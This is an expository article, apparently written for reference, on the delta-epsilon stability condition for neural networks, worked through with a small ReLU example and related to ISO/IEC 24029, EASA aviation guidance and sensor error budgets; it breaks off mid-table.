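# Input-output stability of neural networks under bounded perturbations: the delta-epsilon condition and how its thresholds are chosen

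## The delta-epsilon condition

A trained neural network has input-output stability if a small change in its input produces only a small change in its output. This matters wherever a network runs on measured data, because measurements are never exact. The delta-epsilon condition defines "small" with two thresholds. The input radius, δ (delta), is the largest input change the condition covers, and the output tolerance, ε (epsilon), is the largest output change it allows in response. One counterexample, an input change within δ that moves the output by more than ε, is enough to refute the condition.

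Training alone does not guarantee this property. It adjusts a network's internal weights until the outputs match a finite set of examples, but this does not limit how the network behaves between those examples. Christian Szegedy and co-authors drew attention to the problem in 2013. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial chapter for Vehicle, a language in which engineers specify properties of networks, illustrates it with a handwritten 0 that the network classifies as a 5 after a perturbation, even though the digit still looks like a 0 to a person. *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning* (Delattre, 2025) still starts from the observation that small input changes can drastically alter predictions.

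### Stating the condition

Once training has ended, a network is an ordinary mathematical function, f. It takes a list of numbers x (sensor readings, say, or pixel brightnesses) and returns another list, f(x). Measuring how far a list has moved takes a norm, which is a rule for the size of a change, written ‖·‖. The maximum norm takes the largest change in any one coordinate. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Given a norm for the inputs and a norm for the outputs, the condition is:

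if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbations that a given δ permits depend heavily on the norm. Each image in Vehicle's tutorial is a list of 784 numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1, one for each of its 28 × 28 pixels. Brightening every pixel by 0.005 is a change of 0.005 in the maximum norm but 0.14 in the Euclidean norm. A Euclidean radius of 0.005 would allow a uniform brightening of only about 0.00018 per pixel. A radius is therefore incomplete without its norm, and there is no general recipe for choosing one. *Formal methods and software engineering for DL* (Hains, Jakobsson and Khmelevsky, 2019), a survey from Huawei's Paris laboratory, lists the choice of metric among the deep questions that specifications of this kind leave open.

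### Local and global forms

The formula above does not yet settle which inputs x and x′ it applies to, and there are two standard answers.

A network f is locally stable at a given input x₀ if ‖f(x′) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ ε for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ δ. Only x′ varies, over a ball around x₀ that contains infinitely many points, so testing some of them can find a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists.

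Global stability concerns a whole input domain D. For every x in D, and for every x′ in D with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, the outputs must lie within ε of each other. Now both points vary. This amounts to local stability at every point of D at once, provided that the local version also counts only perturbed inputs that stay inside D. (That proviso is common in practice. Vehicle's tutorial, for instance, ignores perturbed images in which some pixel falls below 0 or rises above 1.)

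Local stability at a finite set of test points implies global stability if the points are dense enough, but with a smaller radius and a larger tolerance. If the network is locally stable at a test point t, the outputs at two other inputs in the ball around t may each differ from f(t) by ε in opposite directions, so they are only guaranteed to be within 2ε of each other. If the network is locally stable at every test point and every input in D is within δ/2 of one, then any two inputs within δ/2 of each other share a ball, and the network is globally stable with radius δ/2 and tolerance 2ε. With δ = 0.05, 200 test points suffice for a single input ranging from 0 to 10, but the same grid for five such inputs, in the maximum norm, needs 200⁵ points, or 320 billion. Even a long list of passed local checks is therefore usually far from enough to guarantee global stability.

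### A three-unit example

A very small network is enough to show how the two forms can come apart. It is a ReLU network, meaning that each hidden unit outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum that the unit receives. It has one input x between 0 and 10, three hidden units and one output:

f(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x) + 10·ReLU(x − 1) − 10·ReLU(x − 1.1).

Below x = 1, only the first unit is active and the slope is 0.5. At x = 1, the second unit switches on and the slope jumps to 10.5. At x = 1.1, the third unit switches on and cancels the second unit's slope, so the overall slope returns to 0.5 for the rest of the domain. The output therefore climbs from 0.5 to 1.55 between x = 1 and x = 1.1, then rises slowly to 6 at x = 10.

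Take δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. Since f always increases, the largest output change within the radius occurs at one end of the interval, at x + 0.05 or at x − 0.05. A step of 0.05 along the gentle slope changes the output by 0.025. Each bit of the step that lies on the cliff adds 10 times its own length. If a length s of the step lies between 1 and 1.1, the total change is therefore

0.025 + 10s,

which exceeds 0.1 exactly when s is greater than 0.0075.

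The upward step, from x to x + 0.05, breaks the tolerance when x lies between 0.9575 and 1.0925. The downward step breaks it when x lies between 1.0075 and 1.1425. Local stability fails if either step breaks the tolerance, so the condition fails for x between 0.9575 and 1.1425 and holds everywhere else. The failure region is 0.185 wide, or 1.85% of the domain.

| Input x | Largest output change within δ = 0.05 | Within ε = 0.1? |
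|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | yes |
| 0.9575 | 0.1 | yes, exactly at the limit |
| 0.98 | 0.325 | no |
| 1.05 | 0.525 | no |
| 1.12 | 0.325 | no |
| 1.1425 | 0.1 | yes, exactly at the limit |
| 5 | 0.025 | yes |

The condition also fails at inputs near the steep part of the curve. An input of 0.98 is on the gentle part, where the slope doesn't indicate a problem, but it still fails because a perturbation of at most delta can move it onto the steep part.

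The network is thus locally stable at 98.15% of its inputs, mostly with a factor of four to spare. It is not globally stable, because the inputs x = 1.02 and x′ = 1.07 violate the condition, with outputs of 0.71 and 1.235. Which result should concern an engineer more depends on how often the system operates near x = 1 and what an error of half a unit does there, neither of which the condition measures.

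### How it differs from continuity

The delta-epsilon condition resembles the definition of continuity in calculus. A function f is continuous at x if, for every ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that all inputs within δ of x give outputs within ε of f(x). In that definition, δ is chosen after ε and may be as small as necessary. The delta-epsilon condition instead fixes both numbers in advance, δ from the noise the system will meet and ε from what the system must achieve. Reducing δ to make the condition hold would leave out noise that the system will still meet.

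Every ReLU network, including the example, is continuous because it is composed of weighted sums and the function max(0, z), and a composition of continuous functions is continuous. For ε = 0.1, a δ of 0.0095 works at every point of the domain, since the steepest slope is 10.5 and the output therefore changes by just under 0.1 at most. For any smaller ε, a proportionally smaller δ works. But continuity doesn't guarantee a small change in output when the sensor is off by 0.05. The function would remain continuous even if the whole one-unit rise occurred within an interval a ten-millionth wide.

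The condition does not imply continuity either. Consider a function whose output jumps by 0.05 at every whole number and is constant in between. It is discontinuous, yet it satisfies the condition everywhere with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, because two inputs that close together have at most one jump between them. Hains and colleagues call the condition a "non-limit form of continuity", which is a fair description because it keeps the form of the definition of continuity without the limit.

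### Absolute, relative and per-output thresholds

So far δ and ε have been absolute amounts, the same at every input, but they can also be relative. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), a set of slides on surrogate networks (networks that stand in for more demanding computations), shows the permitted input range as 5% of |X|, where X is the input under test, so an input of 10 may move by 0.5 and an input of 1 by 0.05.

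Relative thresholds suit sensors whose error grows with the reading, but they can cause problems near zero. Suppose the example network keeps its absolute radius of 0.05, but the tolerance becomes 10% of the output. On the first stretch, where f(x) = 0.5x, the allowed change is 0.05x, while the actual change can still reach 0.025. The condition now fails for every x below 0.5, even though the function's slope is smallest there. If the radius is also relative, at 5% of the input, the change is at most 0.025x, half of what the tolerance allows. Mixing one relative and one absolute threshold is legitimate, but the resulting failures may reflect the units more than the network.

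A network with several outputs often needs a separate tolerance for each, since no single ε makes sense for both a temperature and a pressure, for example. The condition then becomes |fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ for each output i. Dividing each output by its tolerance restores the original form, with the maximum norm and ε = 1, so the same theory applies.

Ducoffe goes further and gives each output its own lower bound lᵢ(x) and upper bound uᵢ(x), which need not be symmetric around fᵢ(x). This is useful when an overestimate is harmless but an underestimate is not. For a perturbed input z, one computes fᵢ(z) − uᵢ(x) and lᵢ(x) − fᵢ(z) for every output and takes the largest value. The property holds if this value is at most zero for every z in the permitted range. A positive value is the largest distance by which any output lies outside its bounds.

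The size of a violation can also be used in training. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of schemes that convert logical statements into quantities that training can optimize. In one of them, DL2, the statement a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), which is zero when the statement is true and grows with the violation. For the worst pairs in the example network, the output moves by 0.525 against a tolerance of 0.1, so applying DL2 to the delta-epsilon condition gives a penalty of 0.425.

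### Classifiers

A classifier scores each possible label and reports the one with the best score. The natural requirement is that the reported label stays the same within the input radius. Hains and colleagues fit this into the general form by setting ε to zero when the outputs are discrete. A draft ISO/IEC standard similarly defines stability as output that does not change under specified perturbations.

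The scores behind the label still vary continuously, though, and their tolerance is set by the margin, the gap between the best score and the runner-up. If these scores are 0.70 and 0.20, the margin is 0.50, and their order cannot reverse as long as each score moves by less than 0.25. A tolerance of just under half the margin on every score is therefore sufficient to preserve the label, but it is not necessary, since all the scores may rise together by a large amount without changing their order. Unlike an engineering tolerance, the margin differs from input to input and comes from the network itself.

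The label version only makes sense locally, because on a connected domain the only classifier that passes it globally is one that gives every input the same label. If two inputs have different labels, a sequence of steps shorter than δ connects them, and the label must change during at least one step. The two ends of that step are a counterexample.

Near a boundary between labels, a tiny change in the scores can flip the label, as when scores of 0.501 and 0.499 become 0.499 and 0.501. Liu and Hansen therefore argue in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?* that the Lipschitz constant (the largest ratio of output change to input change) captures the instability of classifiers poorly, although it is the most common measure of stability.

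### Stability and accuracy

The delta-epsilon condition compares f only with itself at neighbouring inputs. It does not involve the reference function g, the true relation that the network is supposed to approximate. A useless function, such as one that returns 3 for every input, can therefore satisfy the condition for every δ and every ε, including ε = 0.

The example network shows less trivially that stability differs from correctness. Suppose the true relation is g(x) = 0.5x. Then the cliff is a defect, and the stability check finds it. But beyond the cliff f(x) equals 0.5x + 1, so the network is wrong by 1, ten times the tolerance, from x = 1.1 to x = 10. That is 89% of the domain, and the check passes on nearly all of it. Suppose instead that the true relation has a cliff at x = 1, as a physical system might when a valve opens. Then the network is exactly right, and it fails the check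 between 0.9575 and 1.1425 because the system itself changes sharply there. A network smooth enough to pass the check would misrepresent that change.

### The first formal statements

Much of the current form of the condition comes from a Stanford group's work on verifying ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 ReLU networks, each with 300 hidden units, five inputs describing the encounter and five outputs scoring the possible advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the group's verification algorithm, calls a network δ-locally-robust at an input if every other input within δ in the maximum norm receives the same label. ("Robustness" is the usual word for stability in this literature.) The group tested one network at five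 arbitrary inputs. At three of them, the advisory stayed the same up to the largest radius tried, 0.1. At another, they found a counterexample at 0.05 and proved that none exists at 0.025. They concluded that acceptable radii would have to be set separately for each input.

The same paper also contains a global variant, in which the two values of each output must agree to within ε whenever two inputs lie within δ of each other. This is the full delta-epsilon condition, with δ and ε used as they are now. Proving it was feasible only for small networks.

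A few months later, the same group compared the options more systematically in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). They raised two objections to the label version, which they described as already common. It covers only the inputs that someone checks, and each input needs its own radius, because an input deep inside a region should withstand large changes while one next to a boundary need not. The global version avoids both problems by using one δ and one ε for a whole region. It also allows for boundaries, because it limits the change in the network's scores (its "confidence" in each label) but lets the label change. However, global checks took more computation, so their tool could handle them only on networks with a few dozen units, compared with several hundred for local checks.

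So they proposed a hybrid, (δ, ε)-local robustness, which fixes one input, as in the local version, but limits the change in every score to less than ε, as in the global one. Apart from the strict inequality, this is local stability as defined above, with one tolerance applied to each output. They tested an ACAS Xu network at five inputs with δ = 0.018. The condition held at three inputs with ε = 0.01, at four with ε = 0.02 and at all five with ε = 0.03. Whether the network counted as stable at two of the inputs therefore depended on differences of 0.01 in ε. They left open how to choose δ and ε and which inputs to test.

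Much of the later work on adversarial examples uses ε, rather than δ, for the size of the input perturbation. "Robust at ε = 0.005" in Vehicle's tutorial therefore corresponds to δ = 0.005 in the notation used here.

| Definition | Applies to | Input radius | Requirement on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, *Reluplex*, local | one input | δ | same label |
| Katz and colleagues, *Reluplex*, global | all pairs of inputs | δ | each output within ε |
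| Katz and colleagues, hybrid | one input | δ | each score within ε |
| Hains and colleagues | pairs of inputs | δ | distance at most ε, possibly zero |
| Vehicle | each image in a dataset | ε | same label |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Zurich company developing autonomous flight software, published *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* in March 2020. According to EASA, it was a first major step towards defining "learning assurance", the agency's term for showing that a trained model is fit for use in an aircraft. The report concentrated on performance guarantees for the model in the abstract. Its sequel, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), lists robustness among the properties that may have to be preserved when the model moves from the training computer to the aircraft's hardware,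 where engineers may round the weights to integers or remove some of them.

For that conversion, the sequel gives a condition that is easy to confuse with stability because it also uses ε. It requires the outputs of the original and converted models to differ by less than ε on every input. It has no δ, and it compares two models on the same input, whereas the stability condition compares one model's outputs on two inputs. The two conditions can be combined. If the original model is stable with tolerance 0.1, and the converted model's outputs differ from the original's by at most 0.01, then the converted model is stable over the same input radius with tolerance 0.12, because the conversion error can enter once at each of the two inputs.

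## What standards and aviation guidance ask for

Two sets of documents call for developers to check stability. One is ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The other is EASA's guidance on machine learning in aviation. Both describe in some detail what a developer should show, but let the developer choose the values of δ and ε.

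### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

Part 1 of the series, a technical report from 2021, is an overview of techniques for assessing robustness. Part 2, from August 2023, covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds. Part 3, on statistical methods, is a draft.

In part 2, ISO/IEC (2023) define stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which it varies. The two are not simply opposites, because the notes to the definitions tie them to different kinds of input change. A stable network's output stays the same under noise, while a sensitive network's output responds to changes that carry information. (The published note on sensitivity reverses this, probably through an editing slip, since the 2022 draft had it right.) Ideally a network would be both, which is difficult because noise and information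 can look identical. If the reading in the three-unit example moves by 0.05, the network cannot distinguish a sensor error from a real change in the quantity.

A stability property can take a closed or an open form. In the closed form, the developer fixes both δ and ε and asks whether the variation is under the threshold. In the open form, the developer looks for the largest stable domain, which can be done by fixing ε alone and finding the largest δ that works. For the example network with ε = 0.1, the closed property fails at x = 0.98 with δ = 0.05. The largest δ that works there is 0.0286, because the output rises by 0.01 between x = 0.98 and x = 1 and by the remaining 0.09 over the next 0.0086. The largest δ is 0.2 at x = 5 and 0.0095 at x = 1.05, in the middle of the cliff.

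The open form is useful when the noise isn't known yet, for instance when an engineer is still choosing a sensor. But its answer describes only the network, so someone still has to compare it with the sensor's noise.

To prove that a network keeps performing with noisy inputs, developers must state a stability property and describe its domain by clearly defined attributes. The perturbations need not form a ball around an input. In one example from part 2, an image of a car should keep its label under any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Rotation can turn a pixel on the car's outline from dark to bright, so a ball large enough to contain the rotated images would also contain many images that are not rotations of the original.

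ISO/IEC note that developers verify local properties more often than global ones because local ones are easier to specify. Global properties suit inputs with a physical meaning, as in air traffic collision avoidance, where a developer can give a valid range for each input. A developer would find it much harder to specify which combinations of pixels make a valid image.

ISO/IEC recommend stability properties only where the expected behaviour is fairly regular, and advise against them for chaotic systems, in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If a difference doubles every second, two states that start 0.001 apart will be 1.024 apart after ten seconds. A network that predicts the state ten seconds ahead and keeps its two outputs within 0.1 of each other must then be wrong by at least 0.46 on at least one of them. For such systems, the 2022 draft allowed stability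 properties only for comparing networks with each other. The valve from the previous section poses the same problem, but only near x = 1, because its true behaviour is regular everywhere else.

### The draft of part 3

ISO/IEC circulated part 3 as a Draft International Standard dated 8 December 2025. National bodies comment and vote on drafts at this stage, and the wording can still change. Part 2 took about ten months from the end of its vote to publication.

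The draft defines its terms differently from part 2. Stability now means invariant output, or ε = 0. Sensitivity includes the ability to keep outputs "within a certain neighborhood" when the inputs vary, which is the delta-epsilon condition. In part 2, a more sensitive network is one whose output varies more, whereas the draft treats sensitivity as a property a robust network should have. A network's reported "sensitivity" under these standards is therefore ambiguous unless the report says which part it uses.

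Developers must set their thresholds before the assessment and justify them in the documentation. ISO/IEC list factors to base the choice on, including the task, the domain and existing good practice, but give no values. A developer who sets no threshold at the start of a project must set one during design, considering a baseline evaluation of performance. This seems risky, because a threshold based on the network's existing performance may bear little relation to the system's requirements.

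Several of the draft's thresholds are limits on how often the network may fail, not values of δ or ε. Suppose each test checks whether the example network is locally stable at a random input between 0 and 10, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. In the long run the network fails 1.85% of these tests, so it counts as robust if the threshold is 2% but not if it is 1%. Global stability would allow no failures.

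The thresholds still apply after the first assessment. Developers should recheck them when changing the network's numerical precision for new hardware. Once the network is in operation, they must keep testing it against the same thresholds on newly collected data, more often where the risk is higher.

### EASA's four objectives

EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and consists largely of numbered objectives for the "applicant", the company seeking approval. Most objectives come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a provisional suggestion for meeting them. EASA may refer to the paper in individual certification projects, but does not present it as definitive guidance. Four of the learning-management (LM) objectives relate to stability.

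| Objective | What changes | What the applicant does |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | nothing yet | sets stability and robustness metrics and their acceptable levels |
| LM-11 | training data or training settings | analyses how much the resulting model changes |
| LM-12 | the input, through noise expected in operation | verifies how much the trained model's output changes |
| LM-13 | the conditions, such as fog, unfamiliar data or an attack | verifies that the trained model still performs |

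Under LM-02, the applicant decides how to measure stability and what level is acceptable, and documents both. EASA adds that the perturbation should be representative of the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the model is designed to work, so δ should reflect the noise the system will meet. The guidance on ε is less specific. Acceptable levels "generally depend on the use case", so the applicant has to derive the tolerance from the system's requirements.

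LM-11 covers the stability of the learning algorithm. According to EASA, instability may come from replaced data points, added noise, labelling errors, random initialisation or the tuning of training settings. A stable algorithm produces much the same model when these vary slightly. LM-12 covers the stability of one trained model with fixed weights.

Neither kind of stability implies the other, as two artificial algorithms show. The first ignores its training data and always returns the three-unit example network, so the algorithm is perfectly stable, but the network fails the delta-epsilon condition at x = 1.05. The second returns a constant function whose value is the last label in the training set. Every model it returns is perfectly stable, but changing that label changes the model's output for every input.

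The distinction matters whenever a developer retrains a network. If retraining moved the cliff in the example from x = 1 to x = 4, the network would fail on the same share of the domain but at different inputs, and the old test results would not apply near the new cliff. Evidence for LM-12 therefore applies to only one set of weights, and evidence for LM-11 can at most give a rough idea of how much the next set will differ.

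### Covering the whole domain

LM-12 is the most demanding of the four because the verification has to cover the entire ODD, including ordinary conditions, edge and corner cases (rare or extreme conditions), and singular points. EASA defines a singular point as one where a mathematical object is undefined or stops being well-behaved, for instance because it has no derivative. In the example network, these are the kinks at x = 1 and x = 1.1, and a check at either one would reveal the failure. A network with hundreds of units can have too many kinks to list.

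A later objective, LM-16, is to check that the verification is complete. EASA expects the applicant to cover all pairs of ODD parameters for performance and the whole ODD for stability.

It is not obvious how to meet this global objective. The anticipated means of compliance is a set of verification cases, but the number needed for a global guarantee soon becomes unmanageable, as the previous section showed. EASA considers formal methods promising for the related objective LM-13, but notes that in the current state of research they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". ForMuLA, a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace, explored how far formal methods could close the gap between local evaluations and a global guarantee for a maintenance network.

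Cameras add a further problem because an image has far more pixels than the ODD has parameters. A test set can cover every combination of ODD parameters, such as altitude and time of day, and still contain only a tiny fraction of the images the camera might produce. EASA makes a similar point about whether training data are representative, noting that nobody can codify every possible image background. A requirement to cover "the whole ODD" is therefore weaker than one to cover "every input" if the applicant counts only the named parameters.

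### Robustness in adverse conditions

LM-12 and LM-13 overlap, since both include singular points, edge cases and corner cases. But for LM-12 the applicant compares the model's output before and after a small disturbance, while for LM-13 the applicant compares the model's performance with what it should achieve, because EASA defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under all foreseeable conditions.

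LM-13 also extends beyond the ODD, to data unlike the training data and to adversarial cases, which need not follow from any requirement. EASA suggests using optimisation tools to search for inputs that make the model fail, adding them to the data and retraining. This may well make the model more robust, but it also changes the weights, so the applicant would have to repeat the LM-12 verification.

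Applicants must repeat both checks on the inference model, the version they have converted for the aircraft or ground equipment. Objective IMP-09 covers the model's stability throughout the ODD, and IMP-10 covers its robustness.

LM-02, the objective that sets the acceptable level of stability, does not apply to bought-in models. LM-12, which requires the applicant to verify stability, still applies if the applicant has to convert the model for its target platform. The applicant then presumably has to take the acceptable level from the requirements for the larger component. If the supplier has already converted the model, LM-12 does not apply either, but IMP-09 still does.

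### The formula in the annex

The delta-epsilon condition itself appears among the definitions near the end of Issue 02, where EASA defines the stability of a model as

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε, where x, x′ ∈ X and δ, ε > 0.

Both x and x′ range over the whole input space X, so this is the global form. The definition has no exception for systems that really do change sharply, such as the one with the valve, so an applicant would have to allow for sharp changes when setting acceptable levels under LM-02, perhaps with a larger ε near the change.

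The formula does not specify a norm or values for δ and ε, nor does it say whether both are fixed in advance or one is derived from the other. If δ could be chosen after ε, as in the definition of continuity, every ReLU network would pass. Under LM-02, the applicant has to set the levels in advance, which rules out that reading in practice.

EASA requires ε to be greater than zero, which still allows the label version of the condition for classifiers. If any two different labels count as a distance of 1 apart, every positive ε up to 1 forces the label to stay the same.

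The same document also gives both letters different meanings in LM-04, which concerns how well a model performs on unseen data. There, ε is a tolerance on the gap between performance in development and in operation, and δ is the probability that the gap exceeds that tolerance.

### The position in late 2026

None of this is binding aviation law yet. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, the first step in turning its guidance into rules. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. It is generic, and a second proposal is meant to connect it to the regulations for each area of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal. EASA (2026) included only the first in the list of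 recent work it prepared for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

EASA published a newer version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Their industry standard, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, is late. Their August 2025 presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. As of December 2026, the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Two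 companion documents, one with supporting information and one on use cases, have a target of June 2027.

The delay affects the stability objectives because EASA expects to draw partly on progress on this standard to complete its anticipated means of compliance. In the meantime, an applicant has to propose thresholds and a verification method, and EASA can set its expectations in project-specific documents.

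## Setting the input radius from operational noise

The input radius, δ, should cover the largest difference that can arise in operation between the value a network receives and the value it ought to receive. Under objective LM-02, EASA wants the perturbation to represent the operational design domain but leaves the calculation to the applicant. Engineers already do similar calculations in error budgets for ordinary instruments, where they list the sources of error, bound each one in physical units and combine the bounds. For a neural network, they must then convert the combined bound to the scale of the network's inputs.

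### An error budget

So far, the three-unit example network has used a δ of 0.05 without explanation. Suppose its input is a pressure between 0 and 10 bar, and each reading passes through a digital converter and a filter before reaching the network. The invented figures below show how a noise budget might give this value of δ.

| Source of error | Basis for the bound | Bound (bar) |
|---|---|---|
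| Sensor accuracy | 0.25% of the full range, from the data sheet | 0.025 |
| Drift | largest shift between two calibrations | 0.015 |
| Quantisation | half a step of a 10-bit converter | 0.0049 |
| Preprocessing | a filter delay of 0.05 s, with pressure changing by at most 0.1 bar per second | 0.005 |
| Arithmetic | rounding the input to a 32-bit number | below 0.000001 |
| Sum | | 0.0499 |

Several of these lines are easy to get wrong. Data sheets give accuracy as a percentage of either the full range or the reading. The two differ by a factor of ten at 1 bar, where the example network has its cliff. The accuracy figure may be a guaranteed limit or only a typical value. It may also include drift, in which case a separate line for drift counts it twice. The filter reduces random noise by averaging the readings from the last tenth of a second, but its output lags the pressure by 0.05 seconds,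 during which the pressure may have changed.

Dalla Corte's thesis *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (2026), written in collaboration with Leonardo's helicopter division, proposes a table that lists each source of uncertainty with its type and effect. For sensor noise, which engineers can reduce but not eliminate, the entry also describes the mitigation. This is useful here because a mitigation such as the filter changes the budget.

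Differences in arithmetic count toward δ only if they change the input. EASA asks applicants to assess how the training platform differs from the one on which they verify the final model, including differences in mathematical libraries. Engineers may also switch to a fixed-point number format for the target hardware. If the pressure had to fit into an 8-bit fixed-point number, rounding would add an error of up to 0.02 bar, and δ would have to rise to 0.07. Rounding inside the network changes the output but not the input, so it counts against the output tolerance, like the conversion error in the first section.

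Adding the bounds gives a limit on the total error, provided that every line is a true limit. Engineers often take the square root of the sum of the squares instead, which here gives 0.030 bar. That rule is exact for the standard deviations of independent errors. When applied to limits, it relies on the errors rarely all being large in the same direction, so the total error can exceed the result. It is least reliable when errors share a cause, as when heat affects both a sensor's accuracy and its drift. With δ = 0.03, the region where the example network fails narrows from 0.185 to 0.143 bar, although neither the sensor nor the network has changed.

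The budget bounds the difference between a reading and the true pressure. Two readings of the same pressure, such as those from a pair of redundant sensors, can be off in opposite directions and differ by as much as 2δ. Keeping the network's outputs for both sensors within ε of each other therefore requires a radius of 2δ, or 0.1.

The calculation can also be reversed, so that the network's tolerance sets the limit on sensor error. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) treats the largest perturbation that a network can withstand as a contract, in which the network is designed for a maximum sensor error and the sensor designers must guarantee that the error stays within it. For the example network to be globally stable with ε = 0.1, the total error must be at most 0.0095 bar. Even a perfect sensor would not meet this limit, because the converter and the filter alone contribute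 0.0099 bar.

### One radius per feature

Networks usually receive their inputs on a common scale rather than in physical units. A developer might subtract the lowest value of each feature (each separate input) and divide by the width of its range, so that every feature runs from 0 to 1. The subtraction cancels in the difference between two inputs, so only the division affects the radius. If the range is 10 bar wide, a radius of 0.05 bar becomes 0.005.

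Other developers divide by the standard deviation of the training data, so a feature that barely varied in training gets a large radius. If the training temperatures had a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, a sensor error of 2 °C becomes a radius of 4. The large radius reflects a real effect of the sensor error, which can move the input far beyond most of the temperatures the network learned from.

Suppose the pressure network gains a second input, a temperature between −50 and 150 °C with a maximum error of 2 °C. In physical units, no single δ suits both features. A δ of 2 would let the pressure move by 2 bar, 40 times its maximum error, while a δ of 0.05 would let the temperature move by only a fortieth of its maximum error. Scaling both features to run from 0 to 1 helps, but the radii still differ, at 0.005 for the pressure and 0.01 for the temperature, because each error is a different fraction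 of its feature's range.

The solution is a box with a separate radius for each feature:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for every feature i.

As with separate output tolerances, dividing each feature by its own δᵢ restores the ordinary maximum-norm condition, here with a radius of 1. The 5% range in Ducoffe's slides is also a box, with each feature's radius proportional to its value.

Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, used the noise observed in real measurements to set a separate radius for each of two sensors. They trained a network with 32 hidden units to estimate how much fuel an engine had injected. Its inputs were a series of readings from the first sensor and a single reading from the second, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. They set the radius to 0.01 for every reading of the first sensor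 and 0.001 for the second. A single δ for both would have been wrong by a factor of at least three for one of them. Random noise within these limits raised the network's mean relative error from 6.6% to 8.8%, whereas a search for the worst perturbation raised it to 43.9%.

Wong and colleagues explain in one sentence how they get radii from measurements, but they don't specify whether 0.01 is a hard limit or some multiple of the standard deviation. The coverage calculation below shows that the difference matters.

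Converting a radius is harder when preprocessing does more than rescale. If the network received the natural logarithm of the pressure, an error of 0.05 bar would shift its input by 0.005 at 10 bar but by as much as 0.69 at 0.1 bar, so the radius would depend on the reading. An engineer could still find the exact limits by taking the logarithm of both ends of the error interval, because the logarithm always increases.

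In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) studied two small networks that diagnose faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn the satellite. The networks receive histograms that a Python program computes from a series of spin-rate and friction measurements. With domain experts, the group chose perturbations that might affect the measurements: three kinds of random noise, slow sensor drift, missing data and a change of scale. They knew of no tool that could compute every histogram these perturbations might produce, so they perturbed each series ten times, computed the ten histograms and used the lowest and highest values in each bin as the bounds of an input box.

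Longuet and colleagues acknowledge that this box can miss histograms that real noise would produce and include others that noise would never produce. They settled on ten repetitions because adding more changed the box little but sharply increased the running time. Ten still seems few to me as a basis for a guarantee.

With random noise, the next draw has a probability of up to 2/11, or 18%, of falling outside the range of the first ten draws in any one bin. A proof over a box built from these ranges therefore holds for every input in the box, but is only indicative of the network's stability under the noise.

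### What each norm assumes

A box, like the maximum norm, allows every sensor to be at its limit at once, including in the worst combination of directions. This is appropriate for hard limits if nothing rules out such a combination. The Euclidean norm instead limits the total size of the error across all inputs. With two inputs and a Euclidean radius of 0.05, an error of 0.05 in one input means the other can have no error. *Threat Models in Neural Network Verification*, an online guide, recommends this norm where the total size of a disturbance matters more than the change in any one input. The Euclidean norm only makes sense after the inputs are scaled, because squared bars cannot be added to squared degrees.

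The difference between the Euclidean and maximum norms grows with the number of inputs, as with the images in the first section. With 216 inputs, each scaled so that its error limit is 1, a Euclidean ball must have a radius of √216, or about 14.7, to reach the corners of the box. That ball also allows an error in a single sensor of 14.7 times its limit.

Neither norm suits a sensor that fails and reports an arbitrary value. A better measure is the number of inputs that change, regardless of how much each one changes. But a verifier may then have to check each possible set of failed sensors separately. With 216 sensors, there are 216 sets with one failure and 23,220 with two.

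The choice also depends on the tools. Longuet and colleagues needed a box because, to use the verifier Marabou, they had to express the permitted inputs as an interval for each histogram bin.

### Noise without a bound

Engineers often model random noise with a Gaussian distribution, which is unbounded, so some draws fall outside any finite radius. A common choice is three standard deviations, because a single sensor's Gaussian error stays within that limit 99.73% of the time. If n sensors have independent errors and each stays within its limit with probability p, all of them do with probability pⁿ. For 216 inputs, 0.9973²¹⁶ is about 0.56, so about 44% of draws have at least one sensor outside its limit.

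| Limit for each sensor | One sensor inside | All 216 inside | Draws outside per hour, at ten per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 99.73% | 56% | 15,900 |
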